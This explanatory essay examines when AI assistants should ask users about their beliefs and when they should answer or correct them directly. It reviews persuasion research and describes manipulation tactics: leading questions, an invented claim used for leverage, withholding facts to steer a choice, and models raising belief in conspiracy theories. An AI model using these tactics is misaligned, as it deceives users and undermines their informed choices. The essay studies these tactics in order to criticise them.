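The differences in the use of other chatbots could be chance, but the low rating for the assistant in the top row probably isn't. Perhaps students resented its questions because it could already see what it was asking about, while the assistant that couldn't see their work needed the answers. This is a guess, as the researchers didn't test it and students may not have known what each assistant could see. Still, one student complained that the assistant that couldn't see students' work used "circle reasoning", in which it kept answering questions with more questions.

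*Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) is the study whose users most resemble the teacher with the seating plan. Instructors tried a Socratic chatbot and one that gave long explanations, and had no overall preference. Those who wanted a quick answer preferred the explanations, and one said of the Socratic version, "I just want it to give me the solution." Only 39% preferred the version they credited with their learning, so a user's annoyance or enjoyment may not show whether the questions help.

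Repeating an unanswered question doesn't work well. In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026), the learner's next message settled the tutor's question 37.0% of the time after the first attempt, but only 21.8% after the third. Learners who hadn't answered by then may have been the least willing or the most confused, so repetition may not have caused the whole drop. The tutor was also more frustrating than one that answered on request.

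*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) reports that students who want a direct answer tend to bypass a chatbot's guiding questions. Users can easily ignore such questions because the chatbot has no authority to insist and no human is present to make them feel rude or incapable. A chatbot's question may therefore be less humiliating than a doctor's. If the teacher ignores the question and replies "Just do the plan, please", the assistant should still include the correction with the plan, without asking again.

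### Correcting a belief the person never held

An assistant can also be condescending when it skips the question. If it writes "You seem to assume that pupils learn more when lessons match their learning style" to the teacher with the school form, it lectures someone who already knows that this is false. A question would at least have let the teacher say so first.

Going by the surveys of Dekker and colleagues and of Newton and Miah, an assistant that assumes the user believes in learning styles would be wrong about roughly seven in every hundred British schoolteachers and 42 in every hundred British academics. People who ask for a seating plan based on learning styles are probably more likely than their colleagues to believe in them, so both error rates are probably lower for these users. But the assistant should still be much more cautious about attributing the belief to a university lecturer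 than to a schoolteacher.

Research on doctors' opening questions provides some evidence that people dislike it when a questioner guesses the answer. Barnes and Woods describe American research in which patients rated the doctor's communication more highly after openings like "What can I do for you today?" than after openings like "Sore throat, huh?" The doctors weren't assigned their questions at random, so other differences between the visits could explain the ratings. The open question also let patients say what they had come to tell the doctor, which is easier than defending a belief.

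Direct correction avoids both the question and the guess. If the teacher may well know the research, the assistant can add a few words to it:

> "You may know this already, but seating pupils by learning style is unlikely to improve their results. If you need the labels for a form, I can help with that."

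## When does asking become manipulation?

An assistant could word and time a question perfectly and still use it to win the teacher over for bad reasons. Most people would call that manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what makes it manipulative.

### Three conversations with the teacher

Suppose the assistant asks, "What are you hoping learning styles will do for the class?" This is an open question, asked to understand the user's goal. The assistant doesn't know the answer and will use it to decide what to help with.

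The assistant could instead ask a chain of leading questions:

> "You want every child in the class to do well, don't you? And you'd hate to tell a seven-year-old that they can't learn from a book? So wouldn't it be kinder to drop learning styles?"

Here the assistant has fixed the conclusion in advance, and at each step only one answer is comfortable.

The assistant could also ask the teacher, "What worries you most about this term?" to find a way to pressure them. When the teacher mentions the next inspection, the assistant replies that inspectors mark schools down for using learning styles. It has no evidence for this, and chose the claim because a teacher who dreads inspections would probably give in to it.

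In all three conversations, the assistant is right that learning styles are a poor basis for a seating plan.

### Four accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions.

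The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several rival accounts. One is that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. Taken literally, this means none of the three conversations is manipulative, because the teacher has to think to answer. But if every non-rational influence counts, then dressing smartly for an interview is manipulation too. In the philosopher Moti Gorin's more useful version, manipulators deliberately influence people in ways that fail to track reasons.

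On another account, manipulation is pressure that falls short of force. In the standard example, a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient takes the drug to stay on good terms, without believing it is the best treatment.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it goes to something that matters less to the choice.

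| Is it manipulation? | Open question | Leading questions | Question for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, if the assistant would readily say why it asked | Partly: the teacher can feel the push, but may not know the conclusion was fixed | Yes: the teacher takes it for sympathy |
| Failing to track reasons | No | Yes, if the questions would end in the same place whatever the evidence | Yes: the assistant never checked the claim about inspectors |
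| Pressure | No, unless the assistant refuses to help without an answer | Mildly: disagreeing means seeming unkind to children | Yes, if fear makes the teacher give in |
| Faulty mental states | No | Yes: the teacher thinks about kindness when the issue is whether matching works | Yes: the teacher ends up with an unfounded fear |

The accounts agree about the open question and the question asked for leverage, and disagree mostly about the leading questions. Each also has a known gap. The hidden-influence account misses guilt trips and nagging because their targets usually notice them. Noggle's original account has trouble with nagging and peer pressure because they don't always create a faulty belief or feeling.

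The gap in the hidden-influence account seems worse for an assistant that corrects people. The assistant could announce that it was about to use the teacher's worries to change their mind, and then invent the claim about inspectors. Its aim would be open, but the teacher would still have changed their mind because of a made-up fact. Users also can't rely on a warning to protect them, since *Just the Facts* found that announcing the aim didn't clearly weaken persuasion.

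Several of these accounts assume a manipulator who knows that the reasons are bad, and it isn't clear that a language model intends anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Michael Klenk's view, which avoids this problem. Klenk thinks a manipulator can simply be negligent, using a method without caring whether it reveals good reasons to the other person. A model whose developer rewards it for changing minds, and never checks how, would fit that description whether or not it has intentions.

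Being right about learning styles doesn't justify manipulating the user either. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person. A common view is that it is wrong unless something more important outweighs it, such as getting a terrorist to say where a bomb is. A seating plan isn't important enough to justify it.

### The case for letting people work it out

The usual defence of questions is that they let people reach their own conclusions. A teacher who reads that learning styles don't work has to trust the assistant or check the studies. If the assistant instead asks how the visual table would help a child with fractions, the teacher may try to explain and notice that it wouldn't, which gives them a reason they understand. If manipulation interferes with someone's reasoning, a good question seems to do the opposite.

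This is convincing for a maths problem, where learners can check each step themselves. It is less convincing for learning styles, because if questions alone change the teacher's mind, the change isn't based on the research.

The questioner also chooses what the teacher will doubt. An assistant that prefers to seat pupils by who works well together could ask the teacher for three problems with seating them by learning style and none with its own plan. The teacher would do all the thinking, but only about one of the two plans. Since reflection may weaken true beliefs as well as false ones, the teacher could abandon a good idea this way.

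A loaded question is harder to challenge than a statement. "Labels hold children back" is a claim the teacher can dispute or look up. "How will you help the children whom the labels hold back?" contains the same claim, but to dispute it, the teacher first has to object to the question. If they think the assistant is only curious, they may not look for a claim.

Every question may steer people somewhere, but an assistant can still avoid choosing questions just because they lead to agreement. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how people see their options, similarly argue that influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers them with a story about a crowded train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

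Leading questions are fine when the user knows about them and wants them, as with a tutor who guides a student to an answer. The teacher with the seating plan hasn't agreed to that, so the assistant should at least say what it thinks before asking.

### Why beliefs are useful to a persuader

Someone who knows what you believe and want also knows which true facts to keep from you. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game that depends on this knowledge. A persuader chats with a target, who must choose one of three proposals. The persuader knows all the facts about the proposals, while the target knows only some. The persuader can't lie but can decide which facts to reveal.

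In one round, about AI policy, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, and the target starts out preferring C. The target dislikes fast AI development and likes public trust in AI. If the persuader reveals that A would slow development and C would speed it up, the target switches to A. But B would both slow development and increase public trust, so a target who also learned that would choose B. The persuader wins by telling the target two true facts and withholding B's effects.

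The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in half of the setups, and had to ask in the other half. The target was a simple program that answered questions honestly, never volunteered anything and always made the logical choice. In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model. The table shows how often each persuader won.

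| Persuader | Had to ask | Could see the target's mind |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | No better than chance | 78% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

Disclosing information at random would win about 7.5% of the time. The models were bad at finding out what the target thought, but very good at using it once they knew. OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024 and o3 in 2025, so newer models may well be better at asking.

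The follow-up also tested o3 on people who chose according to their own values. o3 won 43% of the games in which it had to find out what they thought, and 94% of those in which it could see their answers to a survey. Human persuaders won 37% and 54% in the same two conditions. The gap between o3's two win rates comes from only 41 games, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included more of the games they had excluded.

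When o3 couldn't see what these people thought, it asked about their knowledge or values less than once per game on average. It mostly gave them many facts, and still won far more often than chance. So a model can persuade people without asking about their beliefs, but knowing those beliefs can make it much better at steering them away from a choice they would make if they knew everything.

### How persuasive current models are

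Larger experiments also suggest that models persuade mainly by supplying information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for positions on British policy. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could earn large bonuses.

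The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each to write, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared, at least against debaters who had practised with the AI that beat them. In another test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

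Other recent results are similar. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that models from four companies were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour as well as opinions.

Knowing about the person seems to add little to political persuasion. Argyle (2025) found no evidence that customised or interactive AI messages did much better than a single generic one, and earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small gain from personalisation. MindGames made the target's beliefs essential by design, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with these. In a debate on tax, a good argument works on many people, and the persuader doesn't have to hide facts. Learning a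 user's beliefs is probably most dangerous when the persuader wants them to choose something they wouldn't if fully informed, as a salesperson might.

In an eight-week field experiment, covert persuasion changed opinions much less than one openly persuasive conversation did. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had the openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points.

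The stealth chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open conversation was about nothing else, so the comparison doesn't show that hiding the aim makes persuasion ten times weaker. It does show that hidden influence can achieve very little. The researchers also point out that chatbots can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger. Karthik Tadepalli similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the large effects in studies haven't appeared in the real world.

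Asking users what they believe could weaken this natural protection. The teacher wanted a seating plan and mentioned learning styles only in passing. If the assistant asks, "What makes you think they work?", learning styles become the topic, and the conversation looks more like the ones that moved opinions by 21 points.

### The same conversation can spread a falsehood

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether conversations that debunk conspiracy theories work equally well in reverse. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model that argued either for it or against it. These are the average changes in belief, in points out of 100:

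| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The first two versions of the model were about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them. People also rated the model's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative when it argued for a theory than when it argued against one. So users can't judge whether a conversation was honest by how respectful or informative it felt.

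Newer models varied a lot when the researchers told them to promote a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and Grok 4 by 20.9, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. After conversations that promoted a theory, a model corrected the false claims. In the GPT-4o experiments where the researchers report the result, this correction left belief lower than at the start.

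Instructing the model to use only accurate claims removed about two thirds of the harmful effect and only slightly reduced its effectiveness at debunking. The rest of the harmful effect apparently remained because the model could still select true facts that gave a false impression. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and it is also how persuaders win at MindGames.

### What can differ between users

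An assistant that knows what a user believes can reasonably change the order of its points, the examples it uses and the objections it answers. It shouldn't change its conclusion, how strong it says the evidence is, or whether it includes the facts the user needs.

For example, two teachers might believe that lessons should match pupils' learning styles, one because her pupils stop listening and the other because he read it in a training manual. The assistant could tell the first that many children stop listening during long explanations, whatever their supposed style, and tell the second why manuals still include the idea. It should tell both, with the same confidence, that the research gives little reason to match lessons to learning styles.

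Suppose they then compare their replies in the staffroom. Each might find the other's examples less useful, but neither should find that the assistant sounded more certain with their colleague, or that their own reply left out a fact that would have changed their decision.

The facts a user needs depend on what they are deciding. A teacher filling in a form needs to know what the school will accept, but a teacher who only wants variety doesn't. Leaving out a fact because it doesn't bear on the decision is ordinary editing, but leaving it out because the user might disagree if they knew it is not.

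### A true point that would put the user off

Suppose the teacher writes, "If even one review says it works, I'm keeping the tables." Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger's review did find a modest average gain from matched lessons. The assistant has good reasons to think this doesn't justify the tables, but suspects the teacher will stop reading at the word "gain".

There is a decent case for leaving the review out. Every short answer omits something, and the reviewers advised against widespread matching. A teacher who gives the average too much weight may also have a less accurate view than one who never hears of it.

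Even so, the assistant should mention the review. The teacher has said what would count as evidence for them, and the assistant would be hiding something that seems to meet the test. The teacher would probably conclude that no review had found a benefit, which is false. On Noggle's account that is manipulation, even if every sentence in the reply is true. The assistant can include the review and explain why it isn't persuaded:

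> "One review did find that matched lessons helped on average. But most of its studies didn't meet the reviewers' quality standards, and only about a quarter of the measures showed different pupils doing better with different methods, as they should if the theory is right. I still wouldn't seat the class this way."

The teacher may keep the tables anyway. That is a real cost of honesty, but a small one.

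More is at stake for the mother who is unsure about the MMR vaccine. The vaccine can cause a fever and, rarely, a seizure brought on by the fever. If she hasn't asked about side effects, the nurse may fear that mentioning seizures will make her refuse, and her son could then catch measles. But she needs the information to decide and to know what to do if he gets a fever. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The nurse can tell her about the seizures and add that they rarely do lasting harm and that measles is much more dangerous than the vaccine.

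The assistant can leave out some true points. If the teacher can't stand the education minister, the assistant doesn't have to mention that the minister also dislikes learning styles, because the minister's opinion has no bearing on whether they work.

Researchers don't know how much less persuasive an assistant becomes when it volunteers inconvenient facts. The accuracy instruction in the conspiracy experiments made the model's claims more truthful but didn't require it to present the best evidence for the other side.

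### What happens to the answer

When users explain why they believe something, they often reveal personal information as well. Suppose someone asks whether they can skip their diabetes tablets while fasting, and suggests that it is safe. The assistant asks why they think so, and they reply, "I've done it every Ramadan since my diagnosis." They have disclosed their religion and something about their medical history. The assistant didn't need to know either to warn them immediately to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before changing the dose.

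People can reveal their politics when they explain why they distrust a vaccine or a newspaper. Even if they don't name a party, a model can often infer one from their reasons. If the assistant keeps memories between conversations, the inference may stay there long after the user has forgotten the question.

An assistant that asks people what worries them can hear about their weak points in their own words. Companies have found weak points using much less direct information. *Online Manipulation* reports that journalists discovered Facebook had allowed advertisers to target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure".

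The teacher mentions a dreaded inspection to get better help with the class. If the company later uses the remark to sell an expensive inspection course, the teacher probably won't know why the advertisement appeared. That would be hidden influence, even if the assistant had asked an open question for good reasons. So whether it was fair to ask depends partly on how the answer is used later, which the teacher can't see when giving it. The safest approach is to use the answer for the current reply and then delete it, unless the user wants the assistant to remember it.

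CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some political campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. A voter who thinks they are answering a survey may be giving the campaign material for its next message. Whether voters accept this matters even if the messages change few minds. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion doesn't consider whether people see such outreach as legitimate.

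### When there is nothing to correct

Suppose a parent wants help with a letter to school governors arguing for compulsory uniforms. If the parent simply thinks that children should look alike at school, that is a value, and the assistant has no verdict on it that would need to be the same for every user.

Questioning can still affect such an opinion. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers had an AI talk with people about issues such as housing and immigration, telling it to strengthen some people's views and weaken others'. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that they strengthened anyone's. Losing confidence in a false belief is usually an improvement, but it is much less clear that the parent would be better off feeling less sure about uniforms.

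When a parent wants help writing a letter about school uniforms, the assistant can ask what they want to say, since it can't write the letter without knowing. It can also help them examine their view if they ask. But if it questions every parent who supports uniforms and just writes the letter for those who oppose them, it takes a side without stating an opinion. Before asking a parent to defend their view, the assistant should consider whether it would ask the same of a parent with the opposite view.

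## When should an assistant ask first, and when should it just answer?

An assistant should ask a question first when the answer is likely to improve its reply enough to justify the user's time and effort. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. For the same reason, a doctor has no need to order a blood test if they would prescribe the same drug whatever the result.

### The rule

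The calculation needs a few symbols:

- *t* is the type of user, meaning what they believe or need, and P(*t*) is the chance that this user is of that type.
- *r* is a reply the assistant could give, and V(*r*, *t*) is how much good that reply would do a user of type *t*.
- *a* is an answer the user might give to the question. P(*a*) is the chance of getting it, and P(*t* | *a*) is the chance that the user is of type *t* once the assistant has read it.
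- *c* is the cost of the question, including the user's time and any irritation.

Without asking, the assistant can do no better than the reply with the highest average value:

*without* = max over *r* of Σ P(*t*) V(*r*, *t*), adding over all types *t*

If it asks, it can choose the best reply to each answer:

*with* = Σ P(*a*) × [max over *r* of Σ P(*t* | *a*) V(*r*, *t*)], adding over all answers *a*

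It should ask only if *with* − *without* > *c*.

Asking first almost always has a drawback. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company cut how long its models think by default, because it had seen that users prefer faster responses. A question delays the answer much more than a little extra thinking does, since the user has to write another message.

### The teacher in numbers

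The figures below for the teacher who wants to seat a class by learning style are invented. They run from 0 (useless) to 10 (ideal).

| | Believes the myth | Must fill in a form | Wants variety | Average value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Direct correction | 10 | 2 | 4 | 7.0 |
| Help with the form | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Branching answer | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7.8 |

Direct correction averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.0. The branching answer has the highest average because it is decent for all three teachers, even though it isn't the best reply for the first two.

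Suppose the assistant asks, and the teacher's answer shows exactly which type they are. The believer gets the direct correction (10), the teacher with the form gets help with it (10), and the one who wants variety gets the branching answer (6). The average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, so asking adds at most 9.6 − 7.8 = 1.8 points.

Comparing 9.6 with 7.0 overstates the value of the question, because the branching answer provides 0.8 of that 2.6 difference without asking anything. If the assistant learned to write a better branching answer, worth 9 to each of the first two teachers, the question would be worth only 0.9.

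### Unclear replies and users who leave

Real answers are less helpful than that. Suppose a third of the teachers with a form reply "Help them focus, I suppose", and all the believers write something similar. Six in seven people who answer this way are believers, and the assistant can't tell which ones. Its best reply is still the direct correction, which is worth only 2 to the teachers with the form. The average after asking falls to 8.8, and the question is worth 1.0 instead of 1.8.

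Some teachers will also close the window when they see a question. Suppose those who leave get nothing from the conversation, and each type of teacher is equally likely to leave. If a tenth leave, the average falls from 9.6 to 8.64. If everyone who stays answers clearly, the question stops being worthwhile when about 19% leave. With the unclear answers, the limit is about 11%.

Even among the paid participants in *Just the Facts*, about 5% left during the conversation. Nobody pays the teacher, so 11% doesn't seem far-fetched.

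Asking first may do harm even when the question takes no time or effort, because a language model may be unable to ignore an answer it has read and may end up agreeing with the teacher. The textbook version of this calculation rules out such harm by assuming that whoever asks can ignore the answer. Answering can also make the teacher harder to persuade. In Jordan and colleagues' experiments, stating an opinion first weakened the effects by roughly a fifth. If answering reduced the value of the direct correction by the same proportion, the correction would be worth 8 to the believer instead of 10, and the question would be worth 0.6. Asking for a prediction might instead increase the correction's value by making it more memorable.

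Nobody knows these values for real users, so an assistant can't calculate exactly when to ask. But a developer could estimate some of them, such as how many users leave after a question and how often a user's answer changes the reply. If the answers almost never change the reply, the assistant should stop asking.

### Correcting briefly and then asking

The assistant could also put the correction first:

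> "Seating by learning style probably won't improve results. Is this for your own planning, or does the school need it?"

Teachers who ignore this question still get the direct correction, worth 7.0 on average. The table compares the three approaches using the same invented numbers, assuming that everyone who answers does so clearly and then gets the best reply.

| Share who don't answer | Ask first | Branching answer | Correct, then ask |
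|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 8.6 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| 30% | 6.7 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| 70% | 2.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

Correcting first works as well as asking first if everyone answers the question, and better if anyone doesn't. It also beats the branching answer as long as fewer than about 69% of people ignore the question. This comparison slightly favors correcting first, because people are probably less likely to answer once they have something useful. Teachers who already know that learning styles are a myth may also find the opening correction tiresome.

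A branching answer followed by a question would score even higher, at 9.4 if a tenth of users don't reply. But the message would be long, and a good branching answer often leaves nothing to ask.

No experiment in the earlier sections directly compared asking questions before a correction with asking them afterward. The closest is the MMR trial in which parents read the facts before a chatbot interviewed them. It shows that asking questions after a correction doesn't necessarily make it less effective, but it doesn't show that asking them helps.

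Asking first is still better in a few situations. One is when the user is meant to guess, as in a lesson, since nobody can predict an answer they have just read. Another is when the assistant doesn't yet know what to correct. If a user writes "I know what really happened at the rally", the assistant would have to guess what they believe before correcting it. The assistant should also ask first when it isn't sure that the user is wrong, because the user may know something it doesn't.

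### When the assistant should just answer

Suppose someone writes, "My brother hasn't come home. Can you help me plan what to do until the 24 hours are up and I can report him missing?" Britain and the United States have no 24-hour wait, so the assistant should immediately tell the user to call the police. Asking where they heard about the rule would waste time that may matter to the brother. In the formula, *c* is very large, and *with* is no higher than *without*, because the user should call the police regardless of the answer.

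The assistant can still ask afterwards when the user last heard from him and what he was wearing, which would help the user prepare for the call. In an emergency, the assistant should ask a question before giving advice only if the first step depends on the answer.

Asking also adds little when the message already contains the belief and the reason for it. If the teacher writes, "My visual learners switch off when I talk, so I want them at their own table with picture cards", the assistant already has the answer to its question. The chance that the teacher is a believer rises from the table's 0.6 to something like 0.9. If the other two chances fall to 0.08 and 0.02, correcting directly without asking averages 9.2, and a perfect answer to the assistant's question would raise that only to 9.9.

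An assistant should directly answer a factual question such as "Do learning styles work?" The user has asked for its verdict, and it withholds that verdict if it replies "What do you think?" That reply also prompts the user to add a belief to a neutral question, which may sway the assistant's answer.

An exception is when the right answer depends on a fact about the user. If someone asks whether it's safe to take ibuprofen, the assistant may need to know whether they are pregnant or have had a stomach ulcer. That is a question about their health, not their beliefs about ibuprofen, which don't affect whether it is safe for them.

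### When a question is worth the trouble

Tutoring is the clearest case for asking first. The student expects questions, is unlikely to leave because of one, and may remember the answer better after guessing. A physics tutor might ask, "If you drop a bowling ball and a tennis ball from a table, which lands first?" A student who says the bowling ball can then learn that they land at almost the same time. The tutor should give the answer soon after the guess. If the student says, "I have a test in five minutes, just tell me", another question is much harder to justify.

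The assistant should also usually ask when someone firmly holds a belief for reasons it can't guess. Suppose someone is sure a shooting was staged, and there are ten equally common reasons for thinking so. An answer with a branch for each reason would be unreadable. A general reply might be worth 4 points to this person and a reply to their actual reason 9 (these numbers are also invented), so asking could be worth up to 5 points, nearly three times as much as in the teacher's case.

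In that case "What convinced you most?" is a good question, because one strong piece of evidence is easier to discuss than a list of twelve. The assistant should work out its own view of the main claim before reading the reply. It should then respond once to what the person wrote, without asking a long series of questions.

### A possible delusion

Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are sending them messages through the water pipes, and asks for help with a reply. Asking "What makes you think the messages are for you?" may lead the user to build a more detailed case for the belief. Flatly telling them there are no messages may start an argument, and they might then stop talking to the assistant or to anyone else who doubts them.

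Mental health first-aiders learn to respond to how a person with delusions feels and encourage them to get help, without arguing with the delusion or going along with it. In October 2025, OpenAI added similar guidance to its Model Spec by extending the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. Under that guidance, the model should acknowledge the person's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas.

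So the assistant shouldn't write the reply to the neighbours. It could write:

> "That sounds frightening, especially at night. I don't think the pipes are carrying messages to you, but I can see how upsetting this is. Are you safe right now, and is there someone you trust who could be with you?"

This question is about safety, not evidence. The answer matters because someone who plans to confront the neighbours tonight needs urgent help, while someone who has slept badly for a week may be able to wait until tomorrow to see a doctor.

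Questions that test the evidence do have a place in treatment. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends cognitive behavioural therapy for people with psychosis. A therapist helps the patient re-examine their beliefs over at least 16 one-to-one sessions, which is very different from a chatbot trying to do so in one evening.

The assistant also can't diagnose anyone. Banging in the pipes may come from neighbours doing DIY, and some people are harassed by their neighbours. If the message could easily have an ordinary explanation, it is reasonable to ask "What have you been hearing?" As the belief becomes stranger or the user more distressed, the assistant should ask less about the belief and more about how the user is doing.

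### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI published a rewritten Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that models need to understand human intentions to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. This makes it more important to know what the teacher wants the seating plan for.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that under the new version, the model should cover the likely readings of an unclear request in its reply if it can, and seek clarification as needed. This fits the teacher's numbers, where the branching answer was the strongest alternative to asking.

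An earlier version gave a reason for asking that is close to the rule above. A user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop", and it deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wanted the assistant to consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions as appropriate. Deleting files is hard to undo, so a wrong guess does far more harm than a question. A bad seating plan wastes some of the teacher's time and may cause some awkwardness in class.

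Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, the model should be truthful about what it knows and how uncertain it is. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that users can explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but that it shouldn't take one just because it thinks they want to hear it. A teacher who writes "I'm a big believer in learning styles" hasn't asked for a one-sided reply. In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises like the one in the teacher's request.

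*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which covers the February 2025 version, lists asking clarifying questions as only a guideline and places the rules against lying and sycophancy at the stronger user level. Mowshowitz explains that users can override user-level rules only explicitly, whereas context alone can override a guideline. So if a teacher wrote "Quick, they're coming in from break," the assistant could skip clarifying questions even though the message doesn't mention them, but the rules against lying and sycophancy would still apply.

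The new Spec also covers respect for the user's decisions, using the example of an angry email that the user may later regret sending. GPT can point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". Likewise, if the assistant suspects that the teacher would drop the separate tables after reading the research, it should mention the research, then help with the tables if the teacher still wants them.

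Anthropic relies more on judgement than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model Claude, and is used in training. Under it, Claude should share relevant information by default, which favours telling the teacher about the research unprompted. It also describes influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. By that test, asking the teacher "Is this for a form?" is clearly fine, but asking a question to find the teacher's weak point is not.

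Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026 but had not yet used it in training. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. This ranking seems to favour checking with the user over guessing, at least when a model is about to do something that matters.

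Some developers also offer modes in which the assistant asks questions by default. In July 2025, OpenAI launched study mode for ChatGPT, which gives Socratic questions and hints instead of immediate answers. Anthropic had introduced a similar learning mode for Claude that April. Because students can choose whether to use these modes, the objection to quizzing someone who only wanted an answer mostly doesn't apply.

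### Where the rules conflict

In a learning mode, an assistant withholds answers on purpose, which conflicts with its duty to volunteer information. A student who has chosen this mode has little reason to object, but some information shouldn't be withheld even then. If a chemistry student mentions that they are about to pour water into concentrated acid, the assistant should tell them to stop and add the acid to the water instead. Once the acid is safely put away, it can ask the student to explain why the order matters.

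Memory creates a second conflict. OpenAI's new Model Spec has a section on how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. An assistant that remembers which form of answer a user prefers doesn't have to ask, but remembering the user's beliefs may make it more agreeable. OpenAI's rule against inferring what people want to hear is meant to prevent this, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

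OpenAI's product updates, however, favor shorter exchanges. In its release notes, the company advertised GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, as delivering what users asked for "with less back and forth". An update later that month reduced teaser-style phrases such as "If you want…", and one in May made overly long replies less common. These changes probably improve most conversations. But a model that followed all three preferences too closely would just draw up the seating plan, because asking first needs back and forth, a branching answer needs length, and correcting and then asking often ends in an offer of more help.

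GPT-5.4 Thinking can also show its plan at the start, and the user can redirect it while it is still working. The teacher might see "I'll group the children by who works well together, since learning styles don't predict results" and interrupt to mention the form. A teacher who is happy with the plan doesn't have to do anything, so showing it provides some of the benefit of asking a question with almost no inconvenience.

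Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the new Spec because many of its examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The teacher would be a better example than the deleted desktop. OpenAI could show the same request from a primary-school teacher, a university lecturer and someone who mentions an inspection, and explain why the best first reply differs.

### Teaching a model when to ask

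Ordinary training can discourage an assistant from asking questions, even when they would help. When human raters compare a seating plan with a clarifying question, the plan looks more helpful because they never see the better plan that the question would have led to.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated how a conversation would continue after each response. They then credited a clarifying question for the answer it led to. On ambiguous factual questions, models trained this way were about 5% better at recovering the answers different users wanted than models trained on comparisons of responses without the simulated turns.

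*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri and colleagues, 2024) used a similar idea for personal preferences. One model questioned another model that played a person with a hidden profile. The researchers then trained the first model on the questions that made an ideal reply more likely. After two rounds, its replies beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

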